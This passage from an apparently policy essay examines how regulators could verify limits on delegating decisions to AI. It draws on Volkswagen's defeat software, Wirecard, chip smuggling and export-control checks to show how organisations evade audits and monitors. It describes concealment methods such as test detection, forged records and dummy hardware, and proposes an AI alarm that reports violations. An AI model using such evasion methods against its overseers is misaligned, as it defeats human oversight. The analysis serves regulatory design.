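Suppose that in half of all companies each insider has a 6% chance of reporting, and in the other half everyone is too afraid to report. The average is still 3%, but the chance of a report from 100 insiders drops from 95% to 50%. Adding another thousand insiders wouldn't help, because nobody in the fearful companies would report. With five insiders, the chance only falls from 14% to 13%. The formula based on the number of insiders is therefore most misleading for large organisations, where its results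 are most reassuring.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In this way, the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. It then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

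Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to describe the programme to the West. He defected to Britain in 1989, when the convention had been in force for 14 years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail.

Nearly everyone involved kept quiet for the same reasons. The security services watched them, many knew only their own part of the work, and reporting to a foreign government meant treason. If 10,000 of them had instead each had an independent 0.1% chance of getting word out during those years, the chance of total silence would have been about one in 22,000. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, so he may have seen no wrongdoing to report. Officers who suspect that a rival's army already lets software choose targets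 could feel the same way.

Pasechnik's report came late but was still very valuable. Britain and the United States learned from it which institutes to ask about, and their experts visited several of them in January 1991. Without it, the visits would have been much less useful, because the inspectors would not have known where to look. The hosts denied everything, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year.

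### Fewer people left to report

The Soviet programme needed thousands of scientists, any of whom might have defected, but the more an organisation delegates to AI, the fewer people it needs to break a delegation limit. Here are three ways the insurer could break its limit, assuming again that each insider has an independent 3% chance of reporting.

| Violation | People who know | Chance of a report |
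|---|---|---|
| All 83 doctors click through the AI's drafts | 100: the doctors, managers and engineers | 95% |
| One clerk clicks through the whole caseload | 5: the clerk, two managers and two engineers | 14% |
| The software sends the letters by itself | 2: one manager and one engineer | 6% |

Insiders are least likely to report the most complete violations, because those leave the fewest people to report them. Baker and colleagues recognise a similar problem in AI development. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models, but AI could take over much of that work. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data-centre workers and overseers, especially where rules require human oversight. However, the overseers are little help here, because an organisation that secretly breaks a delegation limit is removing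 them.

One reply is that to replace 83 doctors with one clerk, the insurer must dismiss or move 83 people who remember how the work used to be done. Former employees no longer fear losing their jobs, and some will be angry. But they won't know what the insurer does after they leave, and a new insurer that never hired doctors would have no such witnesses.

People outside the company may also notice violations. In the fraud examiners' survey, 34% of tips came from external sources such as customers and suppliers. A surgeon, for example, could report repeatedly phoning the doctors named on refusal letters and never getting an answer.

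The most convincing reply is that the payroll is enough to detect the second and third violations in the table. Insider reports are most useful for the first, where the staffing looks right but the doctors aren't doing the work. This approach fails when there are few decisions. An armed force that carries out 40 remote strikes a year would need only a handful of officers whether or not it followed the rules, so a violation couldn't be detected from their number, and they would probably be too loyal to report one.

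### AI systems that report violations

If AI systems replace the people who might have reported a violation, perhaps the systems could report it themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They acknowledge that people could remove this training or never carry it out, but note that those people would then be potential whistleblowers.

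An AI system that manages the insurer's queue of claims would have useful evidence, such as a record of someone approving 50 drafts in ten seconds. But it couldn't detect whether a doctor had read the files on paper, and the insurer could feed it false review times. If the system wrongly reported one claim in a thousand, the regulator would receive 1,000 false alarms a year.

Running more copies of the model would also not help in the way that adding human insiders might, because copies given the same information will tend to make the same judgment. If one fails to recognise a disguised breach, the others probably will too.

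It would also be odd to let an AI system decide whom to accuse of leaving decisions to AI. As a sensible compromise, the system could send an alert, with the claim numbers but no medical details, to an official at the regulator, who would decide whether to investigate. This is closer to an automatic alarm than to a whistleblower, and the regulator could require it even if models can't yet be trusted to judge their owners.

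The insurer could still switch the alarm off or buy a model that never had one. Baker and colleagues are right that this would create human witnesses, but there might be only two, an engineer and a manager. At 3% each, the chance that at least one would report it is again about 6%. The regulator would do better to test the alarm regularly by sending through a batch of fictitious claims with impossibly fast approvals and checking that an alert arrives.

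## Deliberate concealment and what exposes it

An ordinary audit will probably find a gap in the records that nobody is hiding. For example, an insurer might forget to connect a contractor's software to the regulator's server, leaving a few thousand claims without a record. But an insurer that switches off an alarm to keep the regulator from learning how it decides claims is being deceitful, and a deceitful insurer works out what the auditor will look at and prepares for it.

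Most audits are better at finding carelessness than deliberate concealment. Auditing standards require auditors to look for fraud too, but acknowledge that a properly conducted audit may miss it if managers forge documents or collude. Of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, only the highest is meant to rule out significant deception.

Auditors can rarely tell from one file whether a violation was deliberate, but they can from a pattern across many files. Deliberate violations tend to favour the organisation and stop during inspections, while careless mistakes sometimes hurt the organisation and continue when inspectors are present.

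### Forms of concealment

The most direct way to conceal a violation is to falsify the records. In 2017 Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals company, admitted that its staff had falsified quality data on products sold to hundreds of customers. An organisation can also behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

Sometimes a company moves an activity outside the unit that auditors examine. Enron used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet. At the insurer, a contractor might use a system that the auditor never sees to refuse claims.

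Managers can also pressure staff to stay silent. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank Wells Fargo to rehire a manager who had lost their job after reporting suspected fraud, and to pay about $5.4 million. The bank contested the order. Such pressure helps other forms of concealment last longer, because people who know about false records are afraid to report them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

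To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. The manufacturer tests the car itself, following a published procedure, and submits the results with a signed statement. It must also describe any device that changes how the pollution controls work. According to Volkswagen's January 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, regulators relied on these documents when they certified the company's diesel cars.

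In its plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors in its engine department realised in about 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough American customers. The company instead used software that detected the official emissions test, ran the pollution controls fully during it and cut them back on the road. Employees of an engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen took part. The deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015 and covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

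The check that exposed the software was cheap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in everyday driving. The engineers asked for about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by one of them (Thiruvengadam, 2019). They fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove the cars on public roads (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014).

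WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. California's air regulator also tested two of the three cars in its laboratory, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. The Volkswagens met the limit there. This difference between the laboratory and the road was much harder to explain innocently than high road readings alone, which steep hills, for example, might have caused.

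The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems until September 2015, when it admitted to the software after regulators withheld approval for its next diesel models. It later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, or about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. In November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported on a fifth criminal trial in Germany, with six defendants.

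A regulator can measure the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust whatever the manufacturer reports, but a regulator checking a delegation limit has no instrument that detects whether a doctor exercised judgment. Volkswagen's software could detect the official emissions test because the procedure was public and always the same. A day without AI at the insurer has a similar weakness, because everybody knows it is a test. Planted errors are more like a road test, provided that the doctors can't tell which files are planted.

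The regulator could also compare the two settings, as the engineers did. Suppose the insurer's doctors catch 95% of errors in an announced exercise but only 40% of those planted in their ordinary work. The regulator would then ask why doctors who can find the errors usually don't. People are more alert when they expect mistakes, so the regulator would first need to know how large the gap is in an office that reviews claims properly.

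Volkswagen's plea agreement also required the company to accept an outside monitor for three years. Volkswagen proposed three candidates, but the Justice Department made the choice and could reject all of them. The company couldn't hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards. An insurance regulator could impose similar terms on a company it caught cheating.

### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because nobody could find €1.7 billion recorded on its balance sheet, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. Other reports put the sum at €1.9 billion. Prosecutors accuse former managers of inflating the accounts for years with invented revenue, some of it booked through shell companies. A former manager in Dubai has largely confirmed the charges. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies any involvement. The court plans to give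 its verdict on 14 January 2027.

Prosecutors say Wirecard's false accounting began by 2015, so it lasted about five years. The accounting firm EY audited the company throughout that time and approved its accounts year after year. Four years before the collapse, an EY employee alleged fraud, including an attempt to bribe an auditor in India, according to PYMNTS's *EY Whistleblower Called Out Wirecard For Fraud Years Before It Went Bankrupt*.

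Confirming a balance with the bank is one of the more reliable steps in an audit. But after Wirecard collapsed, the *Financial Times* reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had relied for three years on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly. Germany's financial regulator also failed as a check on Wirecard. In 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists.

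The evidence against Wirecard came from an insider and journalists. Pav Gill, a lawyer at the company in Singapore, lost his job in 2018 after senior executives obstructed an internal investigation into alleged fraud. His mother contacted the *Financial Times*, according to a profile in the NZ Herald. The newspaper's reporter Dan McCrum investigated Wirecard for six years, and GIJN's *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud* describes the lawyers, private investigators and hackers he faced.

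In October 2019, reporting by the Financial Times led Wirecard's supervisory board to order a special audit from another accounting firm, KPMG. KPMG never received the original bank records for €1 billion of payments, and the trustee in charge of important accounts quit soon after the audit began. Senior managers had kept no minutes of their board meetings and wouldn't sign a declaration that they had disclosed everything relevant, according to The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020). Media Dragon's *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022) reports that the former chief accountant later admitted forging documents for this audit but denied taking part in the wider fraud.

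In its April 2020 report, KPMG could say only that it had been unable to confirm the payments, and Wirecard stayed in business for two more months. Under the insurer's limit, the lack of proof would itself have been a breach.

A direct answer from the bank could have settled whether Wirecard's money existed, but the insurer's bank, mailing contractor and hospitals each hold only part of the evidence. The regulator should get their lists directly, because a list that passes through the insurer is no more reliable than the trustee's documents were. Some of Wirecard's business partners refused to help KPMG, so the insurer's contracts should require its contractors to give the regulator access to their records.

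Both early warnings about Wirecard also support having a reporting channel outside the company. EY risked losing a client, and Gill's superiors were obstructing the investigation. The allegations had much more effect once they reached someone free to pursue them.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Volkswagen and Wirecard are famous because somebody caught them. As the economist Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment.

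Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for fraud like Enron's. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. This misconduct began before companies could have expected the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny couldn't have deterred it.

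Suppose that misconduct came to light at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of the other companies. If both groups had misbehaved equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed everything, the true rate was 9% in both groups. Ordinary scrutiny then caught only a third of it:

chance of detection = share exposed at other companies / share exposed at former Andersen clients

The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 for fraud that auditors exposed, based on only 21 cases, to 0.52 for cases that the SEC pursued. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was that 33% of misconduct comes to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%). It combines fraud exposed by auditors with corrections to published accounts, the two measures they thought fitted their method best. They concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. In *Fraud Power Laws*, Zhou cites another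 estimate, that between 10% and 22% of companies misreport their accounts each year.

Andersen's clients never looked significantly worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or its likelihood from 1998 to 2000. This supports the assumption that they were no worse, which may seem odd after Enron. The difference between the groups also mostly disappeared in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The ratio for securities lawsuits was still 0.63, but it was based on only 53 cases and could have been due to chance.

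The assumption that all of the clients' misconduct came to light is almost certainly false. For example, about a quarter of the clients may have kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. If some misconduct at these clients stayed hidden, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third of misconduct, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

The comparison could also make hidden fraud look more common than it was. The fraud cases were allegations that companies had settled, and a correction to the accounts isn't necessarily fraud. Nervous new auditors and ambitious lawyers may have challenged innocent decisions more often at former Andersen clients than elsewhere.

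The share of breached delegation limits that is discovered could well be lower than the one-third figure for fraud at large listed companies. Investors who bet against a company and lawyers who sue on behalf of shareholders can make money by finding such fraud, but hardly anyone would profit from discovering that an insurer rubber-stamps its refusals.

But a regulator could adapt the method. If it supervised 60 insurers, it could choose 20 at random for a much more thorough inspection and compare the breaches it found there with those at the other 40. Random selection would make the two groups similar on average. The estimate would be rough with so few companies, but the regulator would learn more about hidden breaches from it than from a count of the ones already found.

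### Cheaper forgeries and more thorough checks

AI makes convincing false records much easier to produce. The clearest recent evidence comes from expense claims. AppZen, whose software checks these claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. Such receipts made up about 14% in September 2025, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), and 70.8% by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. The latest figure covers 1,471 fake receipts worth $148,143, or about $100 each.

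AppZen sells fraud detection, and its figures cover only the fakes it caught. The figures suggest that forgers have changed their tools, but forgery may not have become more common. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder says that fakes are still an extremely small share of all receipts.

False review notes may be harder to detect than false receipts, because an inspector can check a receipt with the shop. The insurer's doctors would need about 5,600 hours to write a reason for each of their million decisions. If each reason takes 100 tokens, a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second could write them all in about 28 hours. It could also word each one differently, so an inspector who searched for repeated phrases would find none. A sensible, specific reason used to be some evidence that a person had read the file, but it no longer is.

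AI also lets the regulator read all million records instead of a sample. Some businesses already use machine checking. According to ICAEW, software from the financial technology company Ramp flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days. That total is hard to judge without knowing how many honest invoices the software also flagged.

False alarms matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose the regulator's software flags 80% of rubber-stamped claims and 2% of properly decided ones. If 1% of a million claims are rubber-stamped, the software flags 8,000 violations and 19,800 proper decisions. Examining all 27,800 at 20 minutes each would take about 9,300 hours.

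The flags are more useful for choosing which files to examine. A random sample of 998 flagged claims would include about 287 violations, compared with about ten in a random sample of all claims. Inspectors who recognise only 30% of violations would find about 86 instead of three. The regulator would still need a separate random sample of all claims to find violations that the software misses.

Well-forged records could fool both the software and the inspectors, so software is most valuable when it compares records from different sources. It might find a reason that mentions a scan the doctor never opened, or a decision by a doctor who was on leave according to the payroll. To avoid such contradictions, a forger would have to keep a million notes consistent with the letters, the payroll and the hospitals' files. AI probably helps the forger more when a check relies only on text that the insurer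 supplies, and the regulator more when other people hold some of the evidence.

### Combining checks

Suppose a regulator uses three checks that catch a given violation 60%, 50% and 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%, so at least one catches it 86% of the time.

But suppose all three checks use records that the insurer supplies, and in 30% of cases the insurer forges the records well enough to defeat every check. Each check can still have the same overall success rate if it works better on genuine records, but the combined rate falls to 68%. The table shows how much a fourth check would then add.

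| Checks | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 86% |
| Three checks that forged records defeat in 30% of cases | 68% |
| The same three, plus another check of the same records that catches 60% | 70% |
| The same three, plus a 30% chance of an insider report | 78% |
| Three checks that overlap completely | 60% |

The insider is only half as likely as the extra check of the records to expose a violation, but adds far more because forged records don't stop the insider from reporting it. In the last row, the weaker checks catch only violations that the best check would have caught anyway.

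A regulator should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. These pairs should work well at the insurer:

| Pair of methods | When the first fails | Why the second may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and insider reports | Enough doctors are employed, but they click through the drafts | Many people know |
| Outside lists and planted errors | Every claim has a record, but some records are false | Doctors who don't read the files miss the errors |
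| Sealed records and private interviews | A record was false before the software computed its hash | The named doctor may know that it is false |
| Insider reports and random samples | Staff are too afraid to speak | Fear doesn't affect which files the regulator draws |

The same forgery can fool both a human inspector and an AI tool if they read the same claim files. The insurer's compliance staff and an outside auditor are also a weak check if the auditor relies on the staff's reports. Volkswagen's test results and signed statements looked like two pieces of evidence, but both came from the company. The same was true of Wirecard's accounts and the documents it gave EY.

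An insurer can't easily control its bank, hundreds of hospitals and 83 doctors at once. A state has much more control over its army, because it pays the officers, keeps the records and can imprison anyone who talks to a foreign inspector. All the verifier's methods could therefore fail for the same reason. Adding more methods would help little unless some evidence were beyond the state's control, such as the crashed drones that Kallenborn suggests collecting.

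## Checking across borders: what export-control compliance teaches

A government that wants evidence from inside another country usually needs that country's permission. Export-control officials have worked under this constraint for decades, trying to ensure that foreign buyers use sensitive products as promised once the products are abroad. Checking a delegation limit abroad would be similar, because a foreign organisation may be allowed to own an AI system but not to let it make certain decisions.

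### How export controls work

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers containing advanced AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, controls exports of products that have both civilian and military uses.

1. The seller classifies the servers. A product's code on the government's control list shows why the United States restricts it and which destinations need a licence.
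2. If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies for one, and BIS may attach conditions, such as a ban on reselling the servers. Some applications need extra evidence. To have a sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China considered, a company must state how many it has shipped for use in the United States, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
3. The seller screens the customer. It compares the name with lists of restricted companies and looks for warning signs, such as an order too big for the customer's building. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website points out that, under BIS guidance, "self-blinding" doesn't protect a seller from liability and counts against it.
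4. The seller keeps the records of the sale, generally for five years.
5. Officials may make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the servers are where, and used as, the buyer declared. They can do this before BIS decides on the licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery.
6. A seller that discovers its own violation can report it and hope for a smaller penalty. These reports rose by nearly 80% after BIS raised the cost of staying silent, and the official in charge credited the change, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.
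7. BIS can fine violators or stop them exporting, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The penalties can be large. Fines and other payments in Bureau of Industry and Security cases came to about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. A few big cases explain much of the increase, including a $95 million settlement with the software company Cadence Design Systems.

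US export controls still apply to servers after they leave the country, so a Malaysian operator can break US law by reselling them to a company in China. But US law doesn't give American inspectors the right to enter a building in Malaysia. Someone verifying a foreign limit on delegating decisions to AI could likewise have a clear rule to check but no right to enter the building.

Export controls are an imperfect comparison because decisions, unlike servers, have no serial number or location. Export officials mostly check products, not how companies work. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Commerce Department's inspector general once found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls on sensitive technology were effective. Limits on which decisions AI can make depend on such internal procedures, so exporters' experience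 is more useful for getting access than for deciding what to examine afterwards.

### What eleven officers can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, all but 54 after delivery. Its export control officers, who work from embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. Eleven officers would have had to make almost 150 checks each that year, on top of their other duties. BIS wants 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's account of its fiscal 2027 budget request. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for how many people it needed.

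China gets few of these checks relative to its trade. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), in fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or 0.0097% of nearly 1.8 million exports.

The percentage is less bad than it sounds because, as with the insurer's claims, the number of checks matters more than the share of shipments checked. If buyers had diverted 1% of the shipments, 174 random checks would have had an 83% chance of including at least one diverted shipment. If buyers had diverted 0.1%, or about 1,800 shipments, the chance would have been only 16%. BIS instead picks shipments that look risky, which should improve the odds but means that nobody can use the results to estimate total diversion.

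BIS also lost track of some of its own checks. The inspector general's auditors looked at 642 checks from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in the bureau's system. Officers had never made the visits for 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the buyers on a watch list. BIS's managers learned about these problems from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the software, which couldn't send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

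BIS grades a check as favourable if the officer finds the product in proper use, unfavourable if the officer finds a violation, and "unverified" if the buyer won't cooperate or the officer can't find the product. BIS should add the buyer to the watch list when a check is unverified. A verifier of a delegation limit should use the same three grades. Without the third, an organisation that keeps inspectors out could end up with the same clean record as one that let them in.

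### What happened when China refused checks

An American officer needs the Chinese government's approval to make an end-use check in China. As of 2024, China also required checks to take place within 180 days of shipment, while officers in other countries generally had up to five years. By the time of a check, a buyer may have moved the product, or may be waiting for the deadline to pass.

China allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to a BIS official in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then announced that a company it couldn't check within 60 days might go on the Entity List, which cuts a company off from many American products. Within a year, officers had made more than 130 checks in China. The inspector general's figures show some checks during the years without access,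 but those figures include Hong Kong and visits that officers planned but didn't make.

The threat may not fully explain why checks in China resumed. China had strict pandemic controls for most of the period without checks, and lifted those controls soon after BIS changed its policy. The threat also failed in Russia, where BIS moved every company on its list of unverified buyers to the Entity List. Russia was already under heavy sanctions after invading Ukraine, so its companies had much less American trade left to lose.

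### How chip-smuggling cases came to light

The largest smuggling case so far involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the police arrested two of them and the manager was still at large.

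Prosecutors allege, but have not proved in court, that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and passed many of them on to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the defendants allegedly got past each check. When Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments, the defendants had the holds lifted. They arranged for a "friendly" auditor and produced false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough space for its servers. They also filled warehouses with dummies that looked like real servers. Before Commerce officials visited in December 2025, the contractor and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the dummies.

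Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the three men deceived it too. The account describes the alleged scheme in detail but not how investigators discovered it.

More is public about how the investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce's own monitoring had found suspicious activity in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents carried out an end-use check with Singapore's police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is still open.

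A letter from Senator Cotton's office summarises a press report that Megaspeed's offices were nearly empty and that US officials had found chips still in their boxes at a data centre in Malaysia. An officer who only counted those chips might have reported a favourable result, but asking why nobody had unpacked them would have revealed more.

Singapore opened a separate fraud investigation into servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. It began with an anonymous tip, and Singapore's law minister said no foreign government had asked for it, according to Fortune (2025). In the two cases with a known origin, the first lead came from trade monitoring or a tip, not a routine visit. The Megaspeed visit was still useful because officials already knew what to look for.

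Nvidia's case shows how little a seller may learn about its customers. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and said it had never received a formal warning. According to Republicans on a House committee, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, didn't know or couldn't recall what checks the company had made on Megaspeed. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

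### Proposals for location checks and rewards

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect whether advanced chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The options in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 include on-site audits and a signal from the chip that helps show where it is. In early December, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

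The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

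Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so smugglers could prepare for them. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and the alleged dummy servers illustrate it. Exporters would also have up to a year after the bill became law before the requirement applied.

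A reliable location signal would expose a dummy server, because the real chip would be somewhere else. It would not reveal remote use, because a chip used remotely could still be where its owner declared it. At the December hearing, the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such remote access under export controls.

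The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A House committee had approved a similar bill 43 to 1 in April (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law.

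Informants could receive 10–30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million. A reward in a case that size would be $25 million to $76 million, which might persuade a warehouse manager in Malaysia to take a large risk. The insurer's doctor, by comparison, could expect at most about $66,000 from a share of the penalty.

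### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit files

The dispute over Chinese companies' auditors is a better test of whether pressure can win access to files, because China's refusal began long before the pandemic. The PCAOB has to inspect every firm that regularly audits companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. For more than a decade, China kept PCAOB inspectors out, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Investors saw one of the risks in 2020, when the Nasdaq-listed coffee chain Luckin disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales.

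That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally declared that it couldn't do its job in mainland China or Hong Kong. More than 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

An agreement the two sides signed in August 2022 let the PCAOB choose which audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted files, and interview the auditors. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. Seven of the eight had serious deficiencies. The PCAOB withdrew its declaration in December 2022, and two weeks later Congress shortened the three-year limit to two.

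The inspectors returned in 2023. That November, the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests. China also removed from its confidentiality rules a requirement that its own regulators lead inspections on its territory, although companies still need approval before they hand over state secrets.

China could have had other reasons to compromise, such as a weak economy that needed foreign investment. Still, it had refused for years when refusing had few consequences, and it agreed within two years of a law that made those consequences serious. Together with the change in end-use checks two months later, this timing is fairly strong evidence that leverage led China to grant access.

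However, some of the most sensitive files escaped inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB gained access to the auditors of companies that wanted American investors enough to accept inspection.

Other political aims can weaken a government's leverage too. In September 2025, BIS extended its controls to companies owned by firms on the Entity List. The US government then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 amid trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Governments can also lose leverage by punishing companies that comply. In 2025 some American politicians wanted to delist Chinese companies on security grounds, even though the PCAOB could by then inspect their auditors. A company that expects to be delisted anyway has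 little reason to open its files.

### How a decision can move out of reach

The insurer with a million claims could move part of its work abroad and make its delegation limit much harder to check.

The simplest change would be to run the AI model on a server in another country. This needn't weaken the rule if the rule covers every claim from a Californian patient, wherever the model runs. But the foreign cloud company may hold the only log of what the model proposed, so the insurer should have to keep its own copy of each draft in its own country, with the decision record.

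A bigger problem arises if the insurer sends the claims themselves to a foreign subsidiary or contractor. The regulator can no longer visit the office without notice, and the subsidiary can supply whatever payroll it likes, perhaps one listing 83 doctors who work for a different client. The regulator could still use some of its most useful checks, such as counting the letters and payments at home and putting test files in the queue, but it would lose most of its ability to watch people work and talk to them in private.

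Privacy and secrecy laws may then stop the records from leaving the country. Under the EU's GDPR, a foreign regulator's demand for personal data is not enforceable unless an international agreement supports it, though a company may have other legal grounds for sending the data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. These laws protect wrongdoers, but they also protect people with good reason to keep their data private, such as a German patient who does not want a medical file sent to an American agency.

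Sealed records can avoid part of this problem. The subsidiary sends only the hashes abroad, and the regulator's inspectors travel to read the records they have chosen, as the PCAOB's inspectors did in Hong Kong. The regulator takes its conclusions home, and the medical files stay in the subsidiary's country.

An insider abroad may also lack legal protection from retaliation. Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer at Siemens in China, said that the company had fired him for reporting suspected bribery internally. He sued under the American law against retaliation, but in 2014 a US appeals court held that the law didn't protect him because almost everything in the case had happened outside the United States. Similarly, the law in the parent company's country might not cover the doctors at a foreign subsidiary, and local law might treat their report as a breach of confidentiality.

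### Making access a condition of doing business

Following the lesson of the audit dispute, California could refuse to let an insurer sell policies unless the state's regulator can inspect every office that decides Californian claims. Replacing 83 doctors with one clerk saves the insurer about $20 million a year. If the insurer makes a profit of $400 million a year in California, even a 6% chance of losing one year's profit there would outweigh that saving.

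The threat has to be believable, and a regulator may hesitate to cut off an insurer that covers a million patients. A smaller penalty, such as a ban on taking new customers, might be more believable. A small country would find it harder to make the demand, because an insurer could leave its market without losing much business. Other governments may also copy the condition. If American inspectors can enter an office in Shanghai, China can ask for the same right in San Francisco, and the United States would have to decide whether to agree.

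This remedy reaches only organisations that want something from the verifying state. A foreign army's targeting unit has no customers in California.

### Accepting another country's audits

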